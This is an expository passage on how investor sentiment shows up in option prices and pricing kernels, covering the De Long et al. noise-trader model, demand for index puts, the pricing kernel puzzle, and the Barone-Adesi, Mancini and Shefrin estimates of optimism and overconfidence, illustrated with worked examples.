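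The benchmark predicted a stock's variation from its averages over the past day, week and month. The best sentiment model, which combined many small regressions that used different sentiment variables, had a lower mean squared error than the benchmark for 98.76% of the stocks. The forecasts ran from about February 2016 to February 2021, and the average improvement was 12.74%.

Most of the gain came from a small number of days. On the 10% of days with the most price variation, the sentiment model forecast better for 99.26% of the stocks, with an average improvement of 14.99%. On the other 90% of days, it forecast better for only 27.97%. Halousková and Lyócsa sorted the days by how much prices actually moved, which nobody knows in advance. Sorting this way favours models that tend to forecast higher values. The stocks also went through the same turbulent days, including those of early 2020,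 so the 404 results are far from independent.

Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't correct a bias. In an initial analysis of the whole sample, a 1% increase in the negative tone of tweets was associated with about 0.19% more price variation the next day, and the people who wrote those tweets may have been right to worry. Halousková and Lyócsa compared their forecasts with a model based on past prices, not with investors' beliefs, so their results don't show whether investors overreacted to the news.

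A forecaster needs to know whether investor mood predicts outcomes or the market's errors. Suppose that after a week of alarming headlines, option prices adjusted for risk aversion imply a 6% spread of returns. If the spread after such weeks is 6%, the headlines helped to predict volatility, and the option-implied forecast already included that information. If it is only 5%, investors were underconfident by one percentage point, and the forecaster should narrow the distribution.

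### Why biased beliefs survive in prices

If investors as a whole are too gloomy, someone with better judgement could profit by trading against them, which should push prices back to fundamental value. In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann explained why this may not happen. Their model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend every period. The first always costs 1. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Some buyers are "noise traders", who misjudge its future price by a random amount each period. The others are rational but have to sell their holdings after one period.

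A rational investor who buys the second asset when it is cheap therefore depends on the noise traders' mood at the time of sale. If their mood has worsened, the investor loses money despite having been right about the dividend. Knowing this, rational investors make only limited bets against the noise traders, and the mistaken beliefs continue to affect the price. If the noise traders' errors average zero, the price is

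$$p_t = 1 + \frac{n\,e_t}{1+r} - \frac{a\,n^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2},$$

where $n$ is the noise traders' share of the market, $e_t$ their current error, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their errors, $r$ the interest rate and $a$ the investors' aversion to risk. The second term is the effect of current mood. The third is a permanent discount that compensates investors for the risk that mood will change.

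Suppose half the traders are noise traders, the interest rate is 5%, $\sigma$ is 0.21 and $a$ is 1. The price then averages 0.80 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10, even though the dividend is certain. If the noise traders become gloomy and the price falls to 0.70, a rational investor can borrow 0.70 to buy the asset and must repay 0.735. If the noise traders' mood returns to normal, the investor receives 0.80 plus a dividend of 0.05 and makes 0.115. If their mood worsens and the price falls to 0.60, the investor loses 0.085.

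In the model, noise traders can also earn higher average returns than rational investors. If they are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset and earn more of the reward for bearing the risk that they create. Losses therefore don't necessarily drive them out of the market.

Real traders face additional limits to arbitrage, the obstacles that keep people from correcting wrong prices. A fund that sells overpriced crash insurance needs cash to cover its losses if fear increases. Higher volatility also uses up the fund's risk limit, and lenders may withdraw just when the insurance is most expensive. A manager who bets too early may lose their job before the bet pays off.

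### One-sided demand for index puts

Hedging demand also distorts option prices. Pension funds and other institutions buy index puts to protect their large share portfolios. Few investors want to sell those puts, so dealers do. In a textbook market, a dealer could cancel a put's risk by continually trading the index, so demand would not affect the put's price. In practice, the index can jump before the dealer has time to trade. The more puts dealers have sold, the more of this risk they carry, and the more they charge for the next one.

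Nicolas Bollen and Robert Whaley tested in 2004 whether net buying pressure affects an option's implied volatility, the spread of returns at which a standard formula gives the option's market price. Their measure of buying pressure compares how many contracts buyers and sellers initiated. Implied volatility rose with buying pressure, and the effect was strongest for puts among S&P 500 options and for calls among options on single stocks.

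*Implied volatility sentiment* (Félix, Kräussl and Stork, 2020) gives an extreme example of expensive index puts. An index's volatility can't exceed the weighted average volatility of its stocks, and it equals that average only if the stocks have a correlation of 100%. Using prices from 1998 to 2013, the paper compares puts on the S&P 500 with matching puts on its largest companies. For puts that pay only after a fall of more than 20%, the index's implied volatility was at times so high that it would have required a correlation of 135%.

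Félix and colleagues attribute this to irrational bidding for index puts. However, the stocks they studied made up only 58% of the index's value on average, and a 20% fall is much rarer for an index than for one company, so the two sets of options may not be fully comparable.

Demand pressure can also arise when everyone's beliefs are correct. A pension fund may know the exact probability of a crash and still buy puts at a high price because its rules require protection. The option-implied distribution would then overstate the probability of a crash. If the forecaster had corrected only for ordinary risk aversion, the excess would appear in the sentiment function as an error in beliefs. The forecast would need the same correction whether the excess came from demand pressure or mistaken beliefs.

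### How sentiment moves option-implied distributions

Han (2008), in *Investor Sentiment and Option Prices*, found that the return distributions implied by S&P 500 options change with investor sentiment. When sentiment became more bearish, puts far below the current index level became more expensive relative to other options, and the risk-neutral density became more skewed towards large losses. When sentiment improved, the opposite happened. The relationship was stronger when arbitrage in index options was harder, as the theory of limits to arbitrage predicts. According to Han, rational models of perfect markets can't explain these results. This doesn't rule out rational models of imperfect markets, such as ones in which dealers charge more when they carry more risk.

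Researchers disagree about whether sentiment affects the demand for index options. Han (2004), in *Limits of Arbitrage, Sentiment and Pricing Kernal*, found that the sentiment of institutional investors significantly influenced it. But Ni and Lemmon, in *The Effects of Investor Sentiment on Speculative Trading*, found that demand for index options did not vary with sentiment or past market returns, although demand for stock options that bet on rising prices did. They attribute the difference to who trades, since individuals are active in stock options while sophisticated investors often use index options for hedging. Han's use of institutional sentiment may account for some of the disagreement. If Ni and Lemmon are right, part of the apparent sentiment in index options is a steady demand for insurance.

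Félix and colleagues compared option prices with a model of how returns actually behave. For every day from January 1998 to March 2013, they took the left tail of the distribution implied by S&P 500 options and the right tail of the one implied by options on the 100 largest stocks. They corrected these for investors' attitudes to gains and losses using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. They then compared the tails with a distribution simulated from past returns and measured how much investors overweight small probabilities. In the formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, a probability $p$ receives the weight

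$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}.$$

If $\delta$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If $\delta$ is below 1, small probabilities receive too much weight. The last column of the table gives the weight for an event with a probability of 5%.

| Options | Time to expiry | Median $\delta$ | Days with $\delta$ below 1 | Weight given to a 5% probability |
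|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, left tail | 3 months | 0.68 | 100% | 11.4% |
| Index, left tail | 12 months | 0.45 | 100% | 16.2% |
| Stocks, right tail | 3 months | 0.91 | 64% | 6.4% |
| Stocks, right tail | 12 months | 1.03 | 41% | 4.6% |

The overweighting of large gains in stock options behaved more like changing sentiment. At a three-month horizon, investors overweighted large gains on 97% of days between 1998 and early 2003, a period that includes the dot-com bubble, but on only 35% of days in the following five years. Their overweighting of index crashes persisted throughout and varied much less, which fits a steady demand for insurance better than changing sentiment.

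Félix and colleagues also subtracted the stock figure from the index figure. The difference rises when investors put more weight on large gains or less on crashes. The Baker–Wurgler index explained 17% of the monthly variation in this difference for three-month options, 32% for six-month options and none for twelve-month options.

They then built a simpler measure of fear, the implied volatility of index puts minus that of stock calls, and used it to forecast how much shares would earn above the riskless rate. From 2004 to 2014, the three-month version had a squared error 2.45% lower than that of a forecast based on the historical average. Buying shares when fear was unusually high and betting against them when it was unusually low was also profitable. This would happen if investors were too afraid and prices later recovered.

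But it would also happen if shares offered a higher reward when they were riskier. The strategy had larger one-day losses than any other strategy Félix and colleagues compared it with, and it tended to lose money when the whole market fell sharply. They concluded that part of its profit was compensation for risk, and they could not rule out a risk-based explanation for their results.

The overweighting may not be an error in beliefs. People who buy lottery tickets may know the odds and enjoy the chance of a large win. Félix, Kräussl and Stork treated the overweighting as a bias in beliefs "for ease of exposition" in a 2017 working paper, *Implied Volatility Sentiment*, but as a preference in the published version. To test this, they tried to filter out optimistic beliefs by removing the part of their measure that consumer confidence could explain. The remainder was still related to sentiment,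 but the Baker–Wurgler index and other variables explained at most 36% of its variation, down from as much as 57% for the original measure. This suggests that both beliefs and preferences play a part, although consumer confidence is only a rough measure of what option traders believe.

### The trace each error leaves in PIT values

If a forecaster uses the market's beliefs as the forecast, each error in those beliefs produces its own pattern in the PIT values, the quantiles of the forecast at which outcomes fall. The density of PIT values at any quantile is $1/\Psi(x)$, where $x$ is the return at that quantile. So if investors think a range of returns is twice as likely as it is, the corresponding quantiles contain half as many PIT values as they would if the forecast were correct.

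The table uses the same examples as before, with a true spread of 5%. It gives the number of months expected in a 254-month sample, the length of the Spanish data.

| Investors' error | PIT values to count | If calibrated | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism: mean 1 point too high | Below 0.50 | 50% (127 months) | 58% (147 months) |
| Overconfidence: spread of 4% | Below 0.05 or above 0.95 | 10% (25 months) | 19% (48 months) |
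| Fear of a crash | Below 0.08 | 8% (20 months) | 5% (13 months) |
| Fear of a crash | Above 0.98 | 2% (5 months) | 5% (13 months) |

When the true standard deviation is 5%, the 90% interval of a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 4% extends 6.58 points on each side of the mean. That is only 1.32 true standard deviations, so about 19% of normally distributed outcomes fall outside it. If the forecast mean is 1 point too high, the forecast median is 0.2 true standard deviations above the real one, and about 58% of outcomes fall below it. Conversely, pessimism of 1 point would put 42% of outcomes below the median, and a forecast standard deviation of 6% would leave only about 5% outside the 90% interval.

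Overconfidence is the easiest of these errors to detect. The 22 extra months outside the interval are almost five times the typical variation due to chance, compared with two and a half times for the extra months below the median. The shortage of crashes is harder to distinguish from luck, because it is only about seven or eight months in 21 years. A forecaster might notice the fear of a crash sooner in the right tail, where large gains are more common than expected.

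If the forecaster failed to remove a risk premium, the premium would leave the same pattern as pessimism. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did for Hamill's forecaster.

Sorting months by a measure of mood can reveal errors that cancel out overall. Suppose investors were 1 point too optimistic in half the months and 1 point too pessimistic in the other half. If the measure separated the two halves perfectly, about 74 of the 127 optimistic months would have outcomes below the forecast median, compared with about 53 of the 127 pessimistic ones. That difference is about two and a half times the typical chance variation. The measure can help correct forecasts only if forecasters have it when they make them. Sorting by how much prices moved afterwards would produce a pattern even in a perfect forecast.

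## Estimating sentiment from the pricing kernel

Calibration tests rely on outcomes, and even 254 months of data contain few crashes. Economists can also look for sentiment by comparing two densities for the same day, one estimated from option prices and one from past returns. Dividing the first by the second and discounting the result gives an estimate of the pricing kernel. If economists know how risk aversion alone would shape the kernel, they can attribute any departure from that shape to errors in investors' beliefs.

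### Why risk aversion makes the kernel fall

Because an extra euro is worth less to richer investors, a kernel without sentiment falls as their wealth rises. Economists usually treat a broad share index as a stand-in for that wealth. Under power utility, the kernel is

$$M(R) = \theta\,R^{-\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the gross return on the index (0.8 after a 20% fall), γ is the risk aversion coefficient and θ is a discount factor for time. If γ is 2 and θ is 1, the kernel is 1.56 after a 20% fall and 0.69 after a 20% rise. In logarithms, the kernel is a straight line with a slope of −γ.

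A kernel that rises anywhere is hard to explain. In 1988 Philip Dybvig showed that it lets investors buy the same chances of wealth more cheaply than by holding the index. In this example, the three outcomes are equally likely, the interest rate is zero and the kernel rises between 100 and 110:

| Index ends at | Kernel | Price of a ticket that pays 1 | Index pays | Alternative pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
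| 90 | 1.20 | 0.400 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 100 | 110 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 110 | 100 |

The index and the alternative each pay 90, 100 or 110 with equal probability, but the index costs 99.33 and the alternative 98.67. Investors who knew the odds and cared only about their final wealth would all choose the alternative, so nobody would hold the index.

### The pricing kernel puzzle

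Estimated kernels do rise over part of their range, which economists call the pricing kernel puzzle. Jackwerth (1997), in *Recovering Risk Aversion from Option Prices and Realized Returns*, was among the first to find it. The paper, published in 2000, estimates risk aversion at each level of wealth $x$ as

$$A(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\log f^{RW}(x) - \frac{d}{dx}\log f^{Q}(x).$$

Risk aversion at $x$ is the rate at which the log kernel falls as $x$ rises. If the physical and risk-neutral densities are both normal with the same variance, it equals the difference between their means divided by that variance. A risk premium of 8% a year, or 0.67% a month, and a monthly standard deviation of 4% would give a constant risk aversion of about 4.2. Estimating risk aversion at $x$ requires only the densities near $x$, so Jackwerth could avoid the tails, where estimates are least reliable.

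Jackwerth applied this approach to S&P 500 options with 30 days to expiry on 116 days from 1986 to 1995. He estimated the real-world density from 30-day returns over the previous four years, smoothed and adjusted to have a risk premium of 8% a year and the same spread as the risk-neutral density. Before the crash of October 1987, risk aversion was positive and fell as wealth rose, as theory predicts. After the crash, it was negative around the current level of the index, so the kernel was rising there. The real-world density had kept roughly the same shape, while the risk-neutral density had become more peaked and skewed towards losses.

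Using two or ten years of past returns instead of four made little difference. Removing all the negative values would have required a risk premium above 25% a year. Jackwerth thought the most likely cause was overpriced puts that pay only after a large fall. A simulated strategy of selling these puts gave a better trade-off between average return and variance than holding the index, even after Jackwerth added crashes and transaction costs.

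Rosenberg and Engle (2002), in *Empirical pricing kernels*, criticised the use of four years of equally weighted returns to estimate investors' beliefs, because it implies that the 1987 crash fully affected those beliefs until October 1991 and had no effect a month later. They instead used a model in which volatility changes over time and, for each of 53 months between 1991 and 1995, chose the kernel that best fitted option prices. They found that risk aversion tended to be higher when credit spreads widened, a sign of recession.

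Ait-Sahalia and Lo (2000) made the other early estimate, in *Nonparametric Risk Management and Implied Risk Aversion*. The literature often credits all three papers with the puzzle, but according to Ziegler, in *Why Does Implied Risk Aversion Smile?*, only Jackwerth, and Rosenberg and Engle, found negative risk aversion, though all three found it lowest near the futures price and higher on either side. Ait-Sahalia and Lo estimated one average for a whole period, which could hide months when the kernel rose.

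The pricing kernel puzzle could also come from a mismatch between the two densities, because the risk-neutral density reflects current expectations while the physical density is estimated from past returns. *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle in Forward Looking Data* (Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, 2016) avoids estimating a density from past returns. It divides each month's risk-neutral density by a candidate kernel, rescales the result and calculates its log score on the next month's return. The best unrestricted kernel was U-shaped and had an average log score of 2.00, against 1.98 for the best kernel that never rises.

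They simulated returns for investors with power utility to test whether that gap could be due to chance, and they generally rejected a kernel that never rises. Their strictest test, which assumed a γ of zero, still rejected it on two of four measures of fit. They could not reject it at horizons longer than a month. The evidence for the puzzle is therefore weaker at longer horizons, and the main attempt to measure sentiment from the kernel uses a horizon of one year.

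### Shefrin's decomposition

Among the explanations economists have proposed, such as disagreement between investors and errors in estimating the densities, one is that investors misjudge the probabilities. Shefrin (2008), in *Risk and Return in Behavioral SDF-Based Asset Pricing Models*, set out a framework that adds this error to the traditional kernel. In logarithms, the kernel becomes

$$\log M(R) = \Lambda(R) + \log\theta - \gamma\log R.$$

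The sentiment term $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the sentiment function $\Psi$ plus a constant. For example, if investors underestimate the probability of some return by 2%, $\log\Psi$ is about −0.02 at that return. Without sentiment, the log pricing kernel is just the straight line.

The table shows the kernel for the three errors in the previous section, again assuming that monthly log returns are normal with a mean of 0 and a spread of 5%. Investors have a γ of 2, and θ is 1.

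| Investors' error | Return of −10% | Return of 0% | Return of +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Optimism: mean 1 point too high | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| Overconfidence: spread of 4% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Fear of a crash | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Optimism adds a rising line to the log kernel because optimists give too much probability to high returns and too little to low ones, while pessimism adds a falling line. Overconfidence adds an inverted U because overconfident investors give too much probability to middling returns and too little to both tails, while underconfidence adds a U. If a market has both optimists and pessimists, and the optimists are more confident, the sentiment term can fall steeply in the left tail, rise in the middle and fall again in the right tail.

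The slope of the line for optimism is the error in the mean divided by the variance. In the example this is 0.01/0.0025 = 4, so the log kernel has a slope of −2 + 4 = 2. An economist who saw only this kernel could conclude either that investors were too optimistic or that they liked risk, with γ = −2.

### From two densities to an estimate of beliefs

Barone-Adesi and colleagues applied the decomposition to the S&P 500 for every Wednesday from January 2002 to October 2009. Crisóstomo took the three types of error from a later version of their paper, *Estimating Sentiment, Risk Aversion, and Time Preference from Behavioral Pricing Kernel Theory* (Barone-Adesi, Mancini and Shefrin, 2017). Their 2015 version describes how they obtained the estimates.

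They first fitted a volatility model to past daily returns. It is a GARCH model, which means that today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's surprise:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \beta\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \lambda I_{t-1}\varepsilon_{t-1}^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is yesterday's surprise, and $I_{t-1}$ is 1 if it was negative and 0 otherwise, so bad news can raise volatility more than good news. With the average estimates, if volatility is 1% a day, a surprise of −2% raises it to 1.19% the next day, while a surprise of +2% lowers it to 0.98%. They divided each past surprise by the volatility estimated for its day and drew at random from the results, instead of assuming a normal distribution for the surprises.

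Daily returns contain little information about the average return, so the estimate comes from share valuations. The expected annual return is estimated as 1.2% plus 0.76 times the earnings yield, which is long-run earnings divided by the share price. This gives 5.0% when the price is 20 times earnings and 3.1% when it is 40 times. The coefficients come from a regression of ten-year returns on the earnings yield.

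They then fitted the same type of model to that Wednesday's option prices. They simulated 20,000 paths of the index, calculated each option's average value, and adjusted the coefficients to minimize the squared differences from market prices. They used 121,243 prices in total, about 296 for each date. They did not use the Breeden–Litzenberger formula because very few options have exactly one year to expiry.

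They estimated a real-world and a risk-neutral density from 50,000 simulated one-year paths of each model. The kernel was the discounted ratio of the risk-neutral density to the real-world density. They took its logarithm at 100 returns, mostly between about −31% and +35%, and fitted a straight line against the log return. The line's slope was their estimate of −γ, and its intercept was their estimate of log θ. They estimated $\Lambda$ as the difference between the log kernel and the line.

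Finally, they multiplied the real-world density by $e^{\Lambda}$ and rescaled the result to obtain investors' beliefs. On 21 December 2005, for example, $\Lambda$ was positive for returns between about −1% and +16% and negative elsewhere. Investors therefore seemed to put too much probability on moderate gains and too little on both tails.

Fitting a straight line can hide sentiment. If returns are normal and investors' only error is optimism, $\Lambda$ is a straight line. All the optimism would then appear as a lower γ, and estimated sentiment would be zero. Barone-Adesi and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing the line with any curve that never rises, and most of their results barely changed. This shows that the results do not depend on power utility. But such a curve could also fit the whole effect of an error that only makes the kernel fall faster, such as fear of a crash.

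### Optimism and overconfidence from 2002 to 2009

The kernel changed shape several times. It sloped downward throughout its range at the start of 2002, was U-shaped by December 2003 and had an inverted U shape in 2005. In 2009 it was steep again.

Investors seemed too optimistic and overconfident in the calm middle years of the sample, when share prices rose steadily. They seemed too pessimistic, and at times underconfident, in the more turbulent periods at the beginning and end, especially after autumn 2008. Optimism and overconfidence had a correlation of 0.5. Both tended to be lower after a year of high volatility, and optimism was higher after a year of high returns.

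This pattern affects how investors see the relationship between risk and return. In the real-world densities, expected return rose by 0.12 percentage points for each extra point of volatility, but in investors' estimated beliefs it fell by 0.13 points, so they expected high returns when they expected low risk. From September 2008 the slope in their beliefs turned positive, at 0.07.

The estimates of γ averaged 1.14 and mostly lay between 0 and 3.1, but fell below zero in November 2007. Barone-Adesi and colleagues explain low values with prospect theory, in which people become more willing to take risks after losses. However, a negative γ means that the fitted line rises, and optimism has the same effect in Shefrin's decomposition. The time discount was often above 1 and reached 1.3 in October 2008, which would mean investors valued a euro in a year more than a euro today. Barone-Adesi and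 colleagues cite surveys in which households prefer their spending to grow over time, but an estimate this high may also mean that the intercept includes something other than patience.

### Comparison with surveys and other measures

The estimates generally moved with independent measures of investors' views:

| Independent measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Return expected by financial executives | Investors' expected return | 0.2 (0.6 from 2005) |
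| Volatility expected by financial executives | Investors' expected volatility | 0.8 |
| Professional investors' confidence that there will be no crash | Investors' probability of a fall of more than 20% | −0.8 |
| Individual investors' confidence that there will be no crash | Investors' probability of a fall of more than 20% | −0.6 |
| Extra yield on corporate bonds beyond expected defaults | Investors' probability of a fall of more than 20% | 0.9 |

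The financial executives, surveyed by Duke University, expected volatility of only about 5% a year on average, compared with about 20% in the beliefs estimated from options. Despite this difference in level, the two series were high at the same times.

The correlations show that option prices reflect the beliefs that people report, but not that those beliefs were wrong. Volatility and the probability of a crash rose in 2008 by any measure, including the real-world density. The real-world and investors' probabilities of a fall of more than 20% had a correlation of 0.8.

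Two tests address the errors more directly. In the first, Barone-Adesi and colleagues tried to explain professional investors' crash confidence using the real-world probability of a large fall and the gap between that probability and the one investors assigned. Only the gap was statistically significant, with a t-statistic of −2.0, close to the usual threshold.

In the other test, they regressed the Baker–Wurgler index on its own past values, optimism and overconfidence, using 94 months of data. The t-statistic for optimism was 5.32, and it fell to 3.75 when they added the index's return and the VIX, a measure of option-implied volatility. The t-statistic for overconfidence was −2.22, but the effect was not statistically significant in several variations of the test. The Baker–Wurgler index uses neither option prices nor the earnings yield, so its link with optimism is the best evidence that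 the estimates measure something beyond the method's own assumptions.

### How much of the −0.9 correlation is built in

Barone-Adesi and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.9 between optimism and the objective risk premium, which is the real-world expected return minus the riskless rate. They argue that optimistic investors push up share prices, which lowers future returns. This is plausible, but their method of calculating the two quantities would produce a negative correlation even if the argument were wrong.

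The real-world expected return enters optimism with a minus sign and the premium with a plus sign, which pushes the correlation between them below zero. If investors' expected return and the real-world one varied independently with the same standard deviation, and the interest rate was constant, the correlation would be −0.71. If investors' expected return had half the standard deviation of the real-world one, the correlation would be −0.89.

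Using the earnings yield to estimate the real-world expected return adds an economic assumption. When share prices rise faster than earnings, the estimate falls, which tends to make investors look more optimistic. They may well be too optimistic at such times, since high valuations have tended to precede low ten-year returns. But the conclusion that they are too optimistic comes from the valuation formula, not from option prices.

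The straight-line fit reduces the effect of the real-world mean on estimated optimism, because a lower mean also lowers the estimate of γ and therefore the return investors seem to expect. If log returns were normal with a real-world standard deviation of 20% and a risk-neutral one of 16%, lowering the real-world mean by 1 point would lower investors' estimated mean by 0.64 points, so estimated optimism would rise by only 0.36 points. If the two standard deviations were equal, it would not change.

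Barone-Adesi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a constant premium of 4%. Optimism became more stable but was still large enough to matter, overconfidence hardly changed, and the correlation between the two was 0.6. Optimism also remained strongly linked to the Baker–Wurgler index. This suggests that changes in the earnings yield caused part of the movement in optimism but not its relationship with overconfidence. The analysis can't confirm the −0.9 correlation, because a constant premium can't be correlated with other variables.

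In a regression that included the previous value of the premium, a 1-point rise in optimism was associated with a premium only 0.09 points lower. The effect was statistically significant, but the premium's previous value explained nearly all of its variation.

The correlation between optimism and overconfidence may also come partly from the method. Once the line has removed any overall tilt from the log kernel, both estimates depend on the remaining curvature. On 21 December 2005, the range of returns to which investors gave too much probability was centred on about 7.5%, above the 5% that the formula gives when shares cost 20 times earnings. Moving probability from the tails towards such a range narrows the density and raises its mean, so investors seem both overconfident and optimistic. A U-shaped remainder centred on the same return would make them seem underconfident and pessimistic.

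## Whether the remainder is really sentiment

The estimates of optimism and overconfidence in the previous section come from a remainder, the part of the pricing kernel that risk aversion could not explain. The argument for calling that remainder sentiment has four steps:

1. Option prices give the risk-neutral density.
2. Past returns give the real-world density.
3. Risk aversion gives the pricing kernel a known shape.
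4. Any remaining difference is therefore an error in investors' beliefs.

If an economist gets one of the premises wrong, that mistake also ends up in the remainder, where it looks like a mistake by investors.

### How closely option quotes determine crash probabilities

Dealers buy each option at a bid price and sell it at an ask price. In *The Physical Crash Frontier*, Zhuang (2026) considered every risk-neutral distribution that prices all the options between their bids and asks, instead of fitting one smooth curve. Zhuang then removed risk aversion from each distribution, assuming power utility with a γ of 2, and recorded the lowest and highest crash probabilities. A crash meant the index ended at least 10% below its forward price, the price agreed today for delivery at expiry.

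The data were 1,115 sets of S&P 500 option quotes, taken weekly between January 2013 and August 2023. The table gives the median lowest and highest probabilities.

| Days to expiry | Lowest crash probability | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.71% | 2.11% |
| 30 | 1.42% | 3.29% |
| 37 | 1.97% | 4.53% |

The highest probability that fits the option quotes is two to three times the lowest, even though Zhuang used every traded option that pays only if the index moves away from its forward price. Suppose the real-world probability of a crash within 30 days is 2%. The sentiment function for a crash could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6, so investors might be underestimating or exaggerating the danger. The two extremes are worst cases, and a smooth curve that fits the quotes would give a probability between them.

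Most of the information about a 10% fall comes from a few options. With only the two puts whose strikes are closest to that level, the 30-day range was typically 12.1 percentage points wide. Adding six more nearby puts narrowed it to 2.9 points, and adding all the remaining options narrowed it to 1.8.

The choice of γ adds uncertainty. Zhuang took the value of 2 from a study of one-year returns and did not estimate it for these shorter periods. If the index ends about 14% below its forward price in a typical crash, raising γ from 2 to 4 would lower the crash probabilities by about a quarter.

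The probabilities also depend on very large gains, far beyond the highest traded strike. If $X$ is the index at expiry divided by its forward price, removing risk aversion with a γ of 2 gives a crash probability of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}^{Q}\left[X^2\,\mathbf{1}\{X \le 0.9\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}^{Q}\left[X^2\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{Q}$ is the average under the risk-neutral distribution. The denominator includes every outcome. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the index rises a hundred million times over. This would change the price of any option by at most about 0.01% of the forward price, but it would multiply the denominator by about 10,000 and make a crash seem almost impossible.

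Zhuang therefore assumed that the index could not exceed five times its forward price, a rise nobody expects within a month. Without such a limit, the lowest possible crash probability is zero for any γ above 1. Raising the limit from twice to ten times the forward price reduced the lowest possible crash probability by a median of only 0.0008 percentage points. The right tail is a problem in principle, but this weak assumption solves it. The bid-ask spread is a bigger problem in practice, because it leaves the market's crash probability uncertain by a factor of two or more.

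### Past returns and what investors knew

Estimating sentiment also requires a real-world density, and one estimated from past returns may not include information that investors already have. Suppose monthly returns have had a spread of 5% in recent years, but markets have become calmer and investors correctly expect 4%. An economist who still used 5% would find the same sentiment function as in the earlier example of overconfident investors, even though these investors' expectations were correct.

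Linn, Shive and Shumway (2018), in *Pricing Kernel Monotonicity and Conditional Information*, argue that the pricing kernel puzzle results from flaws of this kind in existing estimators and is not a behavioural or economic phenomenon. They look for the kernel that spreads the PIT values of the actual returns evenly between 0 and 1, instead of estimating a density from past returns. They applied this method to S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2014 and FTSE 100 options from 2002 to 2014.

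Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth found a U-shaped kernel using a method similar to that of Linn and colleagues. They suspect the results differ partly because Linn and colleagues did not rescale each density to integrate to one. If a month's density integrates to only 0.9, its PIT value can never exceed 0.9, however high the return, and this can distort the choice of kernel.

*Characterizing the Conditional Pricing Kernel* (Kim, 2026) added a constraint that pushes the total towards one, and still could not reject a kernel that falls throughout. Missing rescaling is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Kim allowed the kernel to change with market conditions, it was on average consistent with a steady fall up to a monthly return of 8%, but not in the far right tail. In some months it was clearly U-shaped.

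Kim also compared four ways of estimating the real-world density. A window of past returns and a GARCH model both gave kernels that were U-shaped on average. A model with randomly changing volatility gave a weaker rise on the right. Adding jumps to that model gave a kernel that rose in places but was not U-shaped.

Better volatility models do not always remove the puzzle. When Sichert (2018) allowed for lasting breaks in the behaviour of volatility in *The Pricing Kernel is U-shaped*, the S-shaped kernels reported in many studies became consistently U-shaped. *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests For Shape Constraints* (2025) also notes that conclusions about the kernel's shape depend on how researchers account for market conditions.

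Even if Linn and colleagues are right about the kernel's shape, their result does not rule out sentiment. Their method chooses the kernel that makes the corrected densities fit actual outcomes, so the kernel reflects both investors' risk aversion and any errors they tend to make. Pessimism, for example, only makes a falling kernel steeper, just as a higher γ would.

### Risk preferences that change with volatility

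Separating sentiment from risk aversion requires a rule for how risk aversion behaves. The simplest rule is power utility with a constant γ, but it does not fit the data well. *Conditional risk and the pricing kernel* (Schreindorfer and Sichert, 2025) estimates the kernel and the real-world densities together and finds that losses are significantly more painful to investors when volatility is low.

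An earlier version of their work, *Volatility and the Pricing Kernel* (2023), points out that this contradicts two leading theories. In one, people judge their spending against what they are used to, and in the other, they fear lasting changes in economic growth. Under these theories, the price of market risk should either not change with volatility or move in the opposite direction.

Suppose investors always demand a reward of 0.4 percentage points of return a year for each percentage point of volatility. In a model with constant volatility, γ is 0.4 divided by volatility, so it is 4 when volatility is 10% and 1 when volatility is 40%. The table shows what happens if a forecaster always uses a γ of 2.

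| Annual volatility | Correct γ | Actual risk premium | Premium the forecaster removes | Apparent error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4% | 2% | Pessimism of 2 points |
| 20% | 2 | 8% | 8% | None |
| 40% | 1 | 16% | 32% | Optimism of 16 points |

The investors in this example judge every probability correctly but seem pessimistic in calm markets and very optimistic in turbulent ones. Barone-Adesi and colleagues avoided this error by estimating γ separately for each date.

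A new γ for each date does not solve a related problem, which is that volatility can change before the options expire. Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, show that this can put a hump in the kernel even if investors make no errors and the reward per unit of volatility is constant. In one of their examples, annual volatility starts at 30% and immediately changes, with equal probability, to 12% or about 41%. It then stays there for a year. If the reward per unit of volatility is 0.2, the kernel takes these values:

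| Index relative to its forward price after a year | Kernel |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| −11% | 1.16 |
| −21% | 1.22 |
| −30% | 1.19 |
| −38% | 1.24 |

If volatility falls to 12%, the kernel is steep, and a euro after a 21% fall is worth 1.50. If it rises to 41%, the kernel is much flatter, and the same euro is worth 1.10. After a moderate fall either case is possible, so the overall kernel is an average of the two. But a 30% fall almost certainly means that volatility rose, so the overall kernel drops towards the flatter curve. An economist who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this kernel might conclude that investors exaggerate the probability of a 21% fall.

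In S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2023, Shiraya and colleagues found such a hump for moderate falls, and it was more pronounced at longer times to expiry. This fits their explanation, because volatility has more time to change over a year than over a month. They think several causes probably combine to produce the full shape, including heavy demand for puts and disagreement among investors about future returns.

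The link with volatility does not prove that investors are free of error either. Kim found that the kernel for negative returns is higher when market expectations are favourable, and suggests that investors may then be more afraid of losses or less impatient to spend. A behavioural economist could instead conclude that in good times investors overestimate the probability of a fall.

### Ross's recovery theorem

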